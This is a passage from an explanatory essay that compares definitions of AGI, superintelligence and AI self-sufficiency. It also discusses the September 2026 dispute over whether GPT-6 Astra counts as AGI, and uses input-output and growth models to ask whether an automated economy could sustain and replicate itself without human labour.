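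The Remote Labor Index measures paid work more directly, using real freelance projects. Its score is how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the earlier best, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

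This is strong evidence that AI is getting better at ordinary professional work, including work without a simple right answer. But the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver remotely, which excludes the work of electricians and miners. Each project also starts with a client's written description of what they want, whereas in Buterin's thought experiment the AI would have to work out which projects needed doing.

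### A scale with closure conditions

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they could use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) adapts this idea into a scale for AI that runs from simple automated scripts at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, with superintelligence beyond. The scale combines ten measures, including planning, memory, coordination with other agents, embodiment (the ability to act through a body) and economic throughput.

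Chojecki gives a formula for each of ten measures. The autonomy score, for example, depends on how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap were 200 and the system always needed help after 50 actions, its raw score would be 0.25. A weighted geometric mean combines the ten scores, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall. An AI that could do nothing physical would be marked down heavily under this scheme, but not under the tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

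The scale also includes a rate of self-improvement and two conditions that Chojecki calls "closure". Maintenance closure requires a system to keep performing as its environment changes, and expansion closure requires it to extend itself without human help. The changes that Chojecki describes are mostly to software, such as a redesigned web page or a new data format, so these conditions are weaker than Cotra's milestone, which they resemble. An agent could cope with every redesign of a supplier's website and still depend on the supplier's staff. For an industrial economy, closure means making all of its own inputs, which is much harder.

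Chojecki demonstrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it is still a proposal for how to measure AI. It is the closest of these rivals to the self-sufficiency definition. Chojecki expects AGI to come more readily from many coordinated agents than from a single model, and recommends looking at how societies and civilizations organise themselves.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The differences between these definitions became a public dispute in September 2026. At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chip maker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

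Brockman did not formally declare AGI. When asked to, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition of AGI or a test that Astra had passed to qualify.

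Brockman did emphasise the high score on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's skill at operating a computer, which he said was often superhuman in speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. This is impressive, but it does not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

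The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the definition based on ten abilities, thought Astra looked like a real advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he denied that success on ARC-AGI proved Astra was AGI, despite the test's name, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet about ten difficult tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

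Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI. Johnson's objection went further. She did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to support the claim, so on her view better scores would not have helped Brockman's case.

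AGI Society, an association for AGI researchers, checked Astra's results against a long list of proposed tests and found that Astra had no result for many of them. Some of those tests require a body. In the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

The society also cautioned against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's systems had done. OpenAI had just published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Which system did the work matters if AGI has to be a single system, but it would matter much less for Cotra's milestone, which concerns a whole population of AIs that could divide the work.

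### One model under seven definitions

The table applies each definition to GPT-6 Astra. That model is no longer OpenAI's newest, but it was the subject of the September dispute and has a score on the Remote Labor Index.

| Definition | What it measures | Do bodies count? | Does deployment count? | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mental abilities | Performance compared with a well-educated adult | No | No | Unknown, since the project has not listed a score |
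| Learning efficiency | How efficiently a system learns any human skill | Not in the current tests | No | Not established, despite 99.9% on the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup |
| DeepMind's levels | Breadth and performance on non-physical tasks | No | No | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" is unproven |
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at most economically valuable work | Yes, where the work is physical | Unclear | Probably not, given about 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
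| Kardashev-style scale | Ten measures of autonomy, plus self-improvement and closure | Yes | Partly, through economic throughput | Unrated, but probably not, given the weight on embodiment |
| Buterin's definition | Whether AI could carry on civilization | The experiment supplies them | No | Almost certainly not |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Whether AIs and their industry could keep copying themselves | Yes | Yes | No |

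The verdict under Cotra's definition is the most certain, because people still do much of the work that keeps Astra running. The verdict under Buterin's requires more judgement, because nobody has given Astra a hundred million capable robots. But a model that matches a professional on only about a fifth of freelance projects would probably do a poor job of running every electricity company in the world at once.

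The best definition depends on what someone wants to know. A developer looking for weaknesses would learn more from the ten scores of Hendrycks and colleagues than from any overall verdict, because a zero for memory shows what needs work. For a freelance designer worried about losing clients, the Remote Labor Index would be more useful. Neither would learn much from hearing each year that AI still could not sustain civilization.

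Tests have the great advantage that anyone with access can repeat them on each new model, but they saturate. The best systems approach full marks, and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% on the adapted setup in about six months, and its designers are already considering what the next test should measure. Such tests contain tasks that are hard for AI at the time, so success often shows that those tasks were easier to automate than the designers had thought.

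A definition based on self-sufficiency is much harder to weaken in this way, but it doesn't measure partial progress. None of GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra meets it, although their abilities differ enormously.

A better measure of progress could combine the two approaches. Researchers could copy the Remote Labor Index's method but choose real jobs, such as replacing a transformer, repairing a mine's conveyor belt or recalibrating a chip-making machine, from the industries that keep AI running. AI systems would do these jobs with whatever robots were available, and experienced workers would judge the results. The researchers would publish the lowest score alongside the average.

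## How does it differ from superintelligence?

Superintelligence concerns how far AI surpasses people, whereas self-sufficiency only requires that AI can manage without them. An AI population could keep the world's power grids running without being any better at the work than the engineers it replaced. In ChainCatcher's version of his December 2024 post, Buterin also separates the two, calling superintelligence "a completely different matter".

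### Smarter than the cleverest person

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

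Good thought that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. A speaker on British television had argued that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical.

I. J. Good's argument depends on machines designing machines, but it leaves open who would mine the copper and assemble the parts. People could still have most of their jobs after machines took over inventing.

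The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) set a similar standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. It could be a single computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

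The self-sufficiency definition has no such restriction. A population of specialised AIs, organised like a very large company, could keep civilization going without containing anything Bostrom would call a superintelligence.

In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom requires a superintelligence to be far better than humans at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* notes that this excludes systems that are superhuman only at something narrow, such as chess, but includes a person with sufficiently enhanced intelligence. Such a person could not be self-sufficient in Buterin's sense, which assumes that all humans have disappeared.

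Some writers set the standard for superintelligence higher by comparing AI with humanity as a whole. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reserves the term "full" AGI for systems that match or beat top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for AI that outperforms humanity's collective expertise. As a minimum for superintelligence, he suggests picturing many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert and think at 100 times human speed.

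Buterin instead defines AI as superintelligent once keeping humans in the loop no longer adds anything to productivity. He compared this to board games (chess, in Coinlive's version), and thought that even there it had happened only in the past decade. Good had described the earlier stage, when a chess player and a computer did best together because the computer was faster and more accurate and the person more imaginative. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By Buterin's dating, people could still improve a computer's chess for more than fifteen years after that.

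An AI could meet Buterin's definition without meeting Bostrom's. If it were only slightly better than people at everything, consulting them might take more time than their advice was worth. The reverse is also possible if "the loop" in Buterin's definition includes physical work, which his post doesn't specify. An AI far wiser than any human but without robots would still benefit greatly from people who could carry things.

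### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra also uses chess to explain what it would mean for people to add nothing, but she makes that the highest of three levels in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She defines the levels in words, but algebra makes them easier to compare. For any sector of the economy, let Y be its output with humans and AI together, A its output with AI alone, and H its output with humans alone. Removing the humans then reduces output by Y − A, and removing the AI reduces it by Y − H.

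Y is the output of humans and AI together, H is the output of humans alone, and A is the output of AI alone. Adequacy means that AI could produce something without humans (A > 0). Parity means that losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the humans would (Y − H > Y − A, which simplifies to A > H). Supremacy means that output would rise if the humans left (A > Y).

| Humans and AI (Y) | AI alone (A) | Humans alone (H) | Effect of removing humans | Effect of removing AI | Level reached |
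|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 60 | −95 | −40 | Adequacy |
| 100 | 70 | 40 | −30 | −60 | Parity |
| 100 | 103 | 40 | +3 | −60 | Supremacy |

Output can rise when workers leave, even if a manager could have kept them on and ignored them, because idle people still use resources. Suppose total output is 100 units and humans contribute 4 of them, while feeding and supervising them takes resources that could have produced 7. Without them, output is 100 − 4 + 7 = 103. Cotra notes that a person who defers to a chess computer on every move can still draw against another computer. But anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave that person out.

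The two losses need not add up to 100%, because humans and machines make each other more productive. Cotra expects that harvests would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost all their machinery. Farming therefore depends heavily on machines, but it has not reached even adequacy, because the machines produce nothing without the farmers.

This example also shows a weakness in the idea of parity. If farmers without machines could produce only 5 units, machines alone would reach parity at 6, when they were still nearly useless by themselves. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) avoids this problem by saying that a field reaches parity when firing all its human workers would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. Because this comparison removes only recent AI and keeps the tractors, H doesn't collapse merely because people have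 forgotten how to plough by hand, and parity becomes a better sign that AI can do the work.

Small changes to a threshold can greatly change a forecast. Cotra thinks that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median estimate of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Earlier in 2026, she defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, so A is above 75. Greenblatt's threshold for full automation is a slowdown of about 5%, which puts A at about 95. The sector in the table with A = 70 has reached parity but would not meet either threshold.

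### Six milestones

Cotra applies the three levels to two sectors, AI research and AI production (the whole production stack), which gives six milestones. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for every other sector.

She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. According to Greenblatt, her median date for research parity is early 2030. AI would then be doing the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do it today, and she expects this to lead to research supremacy within another year. By then, AIs could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and mining equipment, from far less data than they need now. Automating AI production would then mainly require making enough robots and using AI in enough places.

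Cotra's median for production parity is mid-2032. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity, although his production milestone also requires parity at winning wars. He warns that the gap between two medians exaggerates the likely wait, because every milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate and push back the later median. For example, his median for AI that is better than the top human expert in any important field of research is about 3.5 years after his median for research parity. But if research parity came before 2035, he would expect to wait only about 1.75 years.

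Bare self-sufficiency would come slightly after production adequacy, the point at which machines alone can first make and power more machines, and possibly long before parity. If annual output fell from 100 units to 5 when humans died, the AI population could survive as long as replacing worn-out equipment took no more than 5 units a year. If replacement took 8 units, the population would shrink until it died out.

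Production supremacy is much closer to superintelligence, at least in Buterin's sense. Cotra thinks it would involve such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that humans would be "worse than useless" for almost any goal with a measurable physical result, from mining ore to terraforming a planet. She places this well beyond self-sufficiency. Between the two, AI could do without people but would still be better off with them.

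### One without the other

An AI can make major intellectual advances while still depending on people. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 to an internal model, which AGI Society distinguished from Astra. That model still depended on chip plants that people run, and producing more such proofs would not have made it less dependent on them.

Skill at mathematics alone would not make that model a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires surpassing people in nearly every field. But a system that did meet his definition could be just as dependent on people. Suppose a company switched one on in an ordinary data centre and everyone died the same night. The system might understand power grids better than any engineer, but it would have to get hold of robots and put them to work before the electricity failed. A very intelligent system would have a better chance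 of improvising a solution, but its survival would still depend partly on how many useful machines were within reach.

A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense for years, but it would almost automatically be AGI in Buterin's sense, because his definition assumes the AI is given robot bodies. Ordinary people learn to run mines and power stations, so enough copies of an AI that surpassed the best humans in practically every field could surely learn to do it too.

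It is easy to imagine AI being self-sufficient without being superintelligent, because people of ordinary ability already keep human civilization going. A large enough population of AIs with the same abilities and equally good bodies could presumably do the same. They could even be worse than us at the work. If a robot crew took three times as long as a human crew to replace an electrical transformer, three times as many crews would make up for it.

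Such an economy could also develop slowly. Clark describes a proposal for robot industry on the Moon that would begin with machines like those of the 1700s and advance through later centuries' technology within a few decades. The first generation of equipment would make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, with plastics and rubber to follow. At first the system could not copy itself completely, so it would need supplies from Earth. This is only a plan, but it follows a path people have already taken, which suggests it would not require more than human intelligence.

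### What growth would require

The distinction is less clear under Cotra's definition, because her AIs must keep multiplying until they approach physical limits. Cotra expects this to take them far beyond the frontier of human science. She suggests that they might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. A population that achieved this would have outdone all of human science, so it would arguably be superintelligent by Aguirre's standard. This is awkward because Cotra intended her definition as a minimal threshold.

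Each generation of human scientists has gone beyond the last with much the same brains, so going beyond today's science doesn't necessarily require a mind much smarter than the best human mind. Given enough time, a population of AIs of human ability could also do it. Bostrom would not call that population a superintelligence, just as he would not call the scientific community one.

How long an AI economy would have to make the necessary discoveries depends on how fast it grew. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or about 10 to 13 doublings. An AI economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in little more than a decade, and it would probably need superintelligence to make the discoveries so quickly. One that doubled every 25 years would have roughly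 250 to 330 years.

Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that material shortages would stop growth before then. They argue that economies have always overcome them through greater efficiency, substitutes and better mining. Human intelligence was enough for this, though nobody has done it at a thousand times the present scale.

Cotra's growth requirement therefore makes superhuman science part of the definition again, but it requires superhuman minds only if the growth is fast. A version that required only maintenance would largely avoid both, because the AIs could keep making the same chips and power stations and would need new science only when some material ran out or the environment changed. Anyone who wants to keep self-sufficiency distinct from superintelligence has a good reason to prefer that version.

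### Robots first or superintelligence first?

Good's argument implies that AI becomes superintelligent first and then develops the physical technology that makes it self-sufficient. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described an extreme case in which an AI improves itself to radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours. That would be too little time to build a robot economy. He also allowed for a more gradual transition with several competing systems.

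In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to come before AI that could sustain civilization without humans. He thinks AI will automate AI research and become vastly smarter than people, then solve robotics and set off an industrial explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* supports this order by comparing how long AI would have to wait to benefit from its own work. Better AI software only requires training a new model, while increasing chip production requires building new plants.

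Another reason, according to Davidson and Hadshar, is that intellectual work leaves a great deal of data for AI to learn from, such as documents and meeting notes, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. They add that software is much easier to copy than robots. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

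Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in Lee's society of people with earpieces. They guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold. They attribute roughly a factor of two to more productive workers, three to better-run organisations, and two to office workers moving into manual jobs. These estimates are loose, and errors in them would compound because the factors are multiplied together.

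In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures. AI would become self-sufficient during the second stage, once the robots no longer needed human help anywhere in the AI production stack.

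A superintelligence might not need all those factories. In her debate with Lee, Cotra described a second route, in which AIs in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that can replicate themselves. Lee thought enough smart AIs would probably work something out, but that it could take decades. He and Cotra disagree about how quickly minds far better than ours could discover radically new technology.

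Greenblatt's experience with AI agents gives Lee some support. His spring 2026 post for Redwood Research describes agents that did months of work on software tasks when the results were easy to check, because they could keep testing and correcting their work. They were much weaker where progress depended on judgement. He thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts at getting the most out of expensive experiments. A superintelligence would by definition have that skill, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and equipment to be built.

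AI could also become self-sufficient before it becomes superintelligent, if companies filled mines, power stations and chip plants with robots while AI was still only about as able as people. This would take a very large number of machines but no scientific breakthrough. Robot production is nowhere near large enough for this yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that output of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a tiny base, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work.

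On present evidence, superintelligence looks more likely to come first, before AI that could sustain civilization without humans, because AI has advanced much further in mathematics and software than in physical work. But the two could still arrive close together. Greenblatt's figures put his median for AI that outperforms the top experts in every important field of research at around the second half of 2034, almost the same as his median for production parity.

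Whether robots or superintelligence came first would affect how much warning people had. If robots came first, anyone could track AI's progress toward self-sufficiency by counting them and recording which jobs they had taken over. If a superintelligence came first and went straight to building microscopic machines, those measures might hardly change until it no longer needed us.

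## What must an economy be able to do to run without human labour?

To run without human labour, an economy has to make everything it uses up, including the machines that replace human workers. Engineers call this closure. Automating a factory is a much smaller achievement. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant planned by the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC, where robots would build other robots with only 100 supervisors. The company expected that within five years, 200 people there would do work that would take more than 2,000 in an ordinary factory. But the plant would still have to buy steel and electricity from companies that depended on human workers.

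### A factory on the Moon

In 1980, a NASA study group worked out what a factory on the Moon would need to build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the group's design, a 100-ton "seed" that would mine lunar soil and turn it into 100 tons of its own components each year. If all the machines worked together on each new copy, output could reach about a million tons a year within a decade.

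The mathematician John von Neumann began the theory of self-replicating machines in the years after the Second World War. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts that would follow instructions on a tape, assemble a copy of itself and then copy the tape. This model is limited because the machine doesn't have to make the parts. The NASA group considered an extreme version, in which a robot could reproduce just by putting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise finished. Whoever built the unfinished robots would have done nearly all the work.

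Under Freitas and Gilbreath's test for closure, a factory is fully self-replicating only if it can make every one of its parts. It must also generate enough energy and control all the work, so they distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A lunar factory that engineers directed by radio from Earth would lack information closure, the kind that better AI most directly provides. A self-replicating factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

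Earlier studies had estimated that factories in space could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", meaning light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Like vitamins, they are needed only in tiny amounts but are essential. Suppose the lunar factory made everything except ball bearings, and the shipments from Earth stopped. The mining robots would seize up as their bearings wore out, the chemical plant would run out of soil to process, and the workshops would run out of metal. The factory would stop even though it could still make 96% of its parts. A large stock of bearings would only delay this.

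The last few per cent of a lunar factory's materials would also require the most soil. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that a factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of new machinery, depending on the design, to obtain more than 90% of its materials. To obtain all of them, a factory built from 18 chemical elements would need 45 kilograms, and one that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need nearly 3,000. Some of those elements are extremely rare on the Moon, so designing machines that do without them may be a better way to achieve closure than mining them.

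The NASA group concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, but that importing the vitamin parts would be more economical at first. It did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Later researchers have kept much the same list of vitamins. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes work by Alex Ellery of Carleton University, whose machines might at first import electronics, actuators and sensors from Earth.

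Industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines. Workers are the main thing it needs but doesn't make. If robots replaced them, industry would have to make the robots too, which could take more resources than the economy can spare.

### Replacing what wears out

One way to check this is with an input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It records what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

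Industries need each other's products. Steel, for example, is made with machines that are themselves made of steel. In 1949, David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published what is now called the Hawkins-Simon condition, a test of whether anything is left over after industries have supplied one another. An economy that fails it uses up more than it makes.

An economy with only two industries, machines and materials, is enough to show how this works. The numbers here are invented. Making a machine uses up 0.4 units of materials and wears out *m* machines. Making a unit of materials uses up 0.3 units of materials and wears out *n* machines. The economy can sustain itself if *m* is less than 1 and:

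(1 − m)(0.7) − 0.4n > 0

Here 1 − *m* is what remains of each new machine after replacing the machines worn out in making it, and 0.7 is what remains of each unit of materials. The last term, 0.4*n*, accounts for what the two industries use of each other's output.

The same result comes from counting all the machines that wear out, directly or indirectly, in making each new one. A new machine needs 0.4 units of materials, but the materials industry uses 30% of its own output, so it must produce 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57, units in total. Making each of those units wears out *n* machines. Making each new machine therefore wears out *m* + 0.57*n* machines in total, and the economy runs down if this exceeds 1.

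| Who does the work | m | n | (1 − m)(0.7) − 0.4n | Machines worn out per machine made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Robots | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Robots that wear out fast | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.07 | 1.10 |

With human workers, the only machines that wear out are tools and equipment. When robots replace the workers, they also count as machines that wear out, so *m* and *n* rise. The second economy still sustains itself, but 79 of every 100 machines it makes replace old ones. The third wears out 110 machines for every 100 it makes, so it shrinks until nothing is left, even though no part is missing and both industries are able to do their work.

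The same numbers also determine how fast each economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. Suppose the first has 100 machines and 200 units of materials. It can turn them into 200 machines and 400 units of materials, doubling in one round of production. The second economy could grow by about 17% per round, while the third would shrink by about 6%.

The economy with human workers grows more per round, but it can double only if the number of workers doubles too, and people take about twenty years to raise. The robot economy grows less per round, but it makes its own workers, so it can keep growing without that delay.

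### Robots in the American economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, did the equivalent calculation for the United States. He took the government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 sectors, and added sectors for robots and computing. Each original sector had to buy computing to replace all its workers, and also robots to replace those who did physical work. He assumed that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace about four full-time workers, and that $425,000 worth of data centre could handle the mental work of about 130.

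Binder then looked for the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. If *x* is the list of what every sector produces in a year, the equation is:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

*A* is the table of inputs that each sector uses up, and *D* is the equipment that wears out and must be replaced. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged, so the left side is what remains after replacing the used inputs and worn equipment. *K* is the equipment each sector needs per unit of yearly output, so the right side is the new equipment every sector needs to grow at the rate *g*. This rate, an eigenvalue, is how fast all the sectors can expand together without changing their proportions.

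Binder calculated that if factories kept their present hours, output would grow at a rate of 0.56 per year, doubling in about 15 months. He then doubled the equipment needed for mining, to allow for poorer ores, and added delays of six months for new buildings and one month for new equipment. With these changes, output would double in about 14 months if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in about 9 months if they never stopped.

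These figures are much higher than today's growth because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is also little reason today to build more factories without workers to staff them. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth, to a doubling time closer to two years at present costs.

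Replacing workers with robots consumed most of the surplus in the invented example, but it makes surprisingly little difference in Binder's results, because robots and chips are a small part of the equipment an industrial economy needs. He writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly. This is slightly too strong, because his detailed figures show the doubling time rising from about 15 months to just over two years at present factory hours. Robots that needed frequent replacement would have a similar effect to expensive ones.

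Self-sufficiency depends less on the exact doubling time than on whether the growth rate is above zero. If it is, the economy can replace everything that wears out and have something left over. An AI economy that met Binder's assumptions would grow much faster than it needs to, so it could be much less efficient than he expects and still sustain itself.

### Getting there from here

Unlike the present American economy, the one in Binder's equation makes mostly machinery, metals, buildings and energy, and few consumer goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he modelled the transition to such an economy, using a simpler table with 71 sectors and keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level.

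Machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities would take the longest, since they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Assuming plausible building delays and saving rates, Binder expects utilities to take four or five years to double and about two more to double again. Scrapping shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most.

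In Binder's model, if factories run at emergency levels, there are 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. This is much faster than Lee's figure of ten to twenty years to reach 100 million, partly because Binder assumes that the technology is already mature and that investors start redirecting money at once. He acknowledges that an initial delay would add time.

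A simpler model in the same post shows why the size of the first investment matters less than one might expect. Suppose investors put a fixed amount *F* each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes at the growth rate *g*. After *t* years its equipment is worth:

(F/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

The exponential term soon outweighs the other terms. The economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of national output each year, and in about twelve even if they put in only 0.1%.

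But the second figure depends on the automated sector being able to copy itself while it is still tiny. A sector that small would have no chip plant and would have to buy its chips from outside. Below the NASA group's unknown minimum size, the sector's growth depends on a larger economy that people still run.

Binder thinks the eventual growth rate could be higher than his first estimate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he assumes an automated economy could switch to better existing production methods, and calculates doubling times of four to eight months. Such an economy would not need offices or driver's cabs. Cheap equipment that wears out sooner would be preferable, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all of the machine's life.

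An economy without human labour might even go back to the production methods of 1947. Since then, companies have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also increases the equipment needed for each ton of steel. Binder estimates that this has more than halved the rate at which American industry could copy itself if labour were free. If robots made labour cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be better than one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder is much less sure of some of these gains than of others, but an economy does not need any of them to sustain itself.

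### From directed labour to robot factories

Closure would come in the second of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, when robot factories take over from AI-directed human labour. They expect a whole set of factories, rather than any single robot, to be able to copy itself, with some factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

They used two methods to estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. First, they note that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night and be better managed. Second, they calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. However, making all the robots would require new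 factories, which are expensive to build quickly. After allowing for this, and for cheaper intellectual labour, they again arrive at roughly a year.

Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, so their estimate is not fully independent of Binder's. They also put less weight on the second method.

They expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. Based on the history of other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. For the third stage, nanotechnology, they think very small machines might eventually double their numbers in weeks or days, because rats can do so in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

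### What the tables can't show

Binder assumes in his calculation that AI and robots can already do all the work, but he argues that a few exceptions would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. He thinks someone would probably have automated the last task by then.

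This is a reasonable argument about growth, though it requires the released workers to have the right skills and live in the right places. A pastry chef could not quickly take over adjusting a lithography machine. It fails as an argument about self-sufficiency, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to do the twentieth task.

The tables also measure inputs in dollars, which can make something essential look trivial. Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal, makes up 2% to 4% of the magnets that motors use at high temperatures, and most of it comes from southern China and Myanmar. An input-output table counts it as part of mining, which is only about 1% of the automated economy's output. Binder studied dysprosium separately and concluded that an automated economy could get enough by mining 50 to 100 times as much rare-earth material as it would use and stockpiling or discarding the rest. Failing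 that, it could use ferrite magnets, which are far weaker. He may well be right, but he could not have learned this from the table alone. The table groups millions of products into 398 sectors, and many of those sectors could hide a similar problem.

The calculation also doesn't account for trade. The United States buys its most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands, and the model in effect assumes that American factories could make such machines from their usual inputs. This matters less for the world as a whole, which imports nothing, but a country could not become self-sufficient just by automating its own industries.

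One reader of Binder's calculation thought that chip production might be the main bottleneck, because no amount of money may be enough to double such a complicated industry every year, though the trouble might come at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more capacity at once. But he accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector, and said he had not studied the chip industry in detail. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, since older kinds don't need the same lithography machines.

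A bottleneck in chips would be much worse for growth than for survival. If chip plants could expand by only 5% a year, the rest of the economy would eventually slow to match, but the AI population could still replace its worn-out chips. It would die out only if chip production fell below the rate of wear, or if the chip plants relied on a machine that only humans could make or repair.

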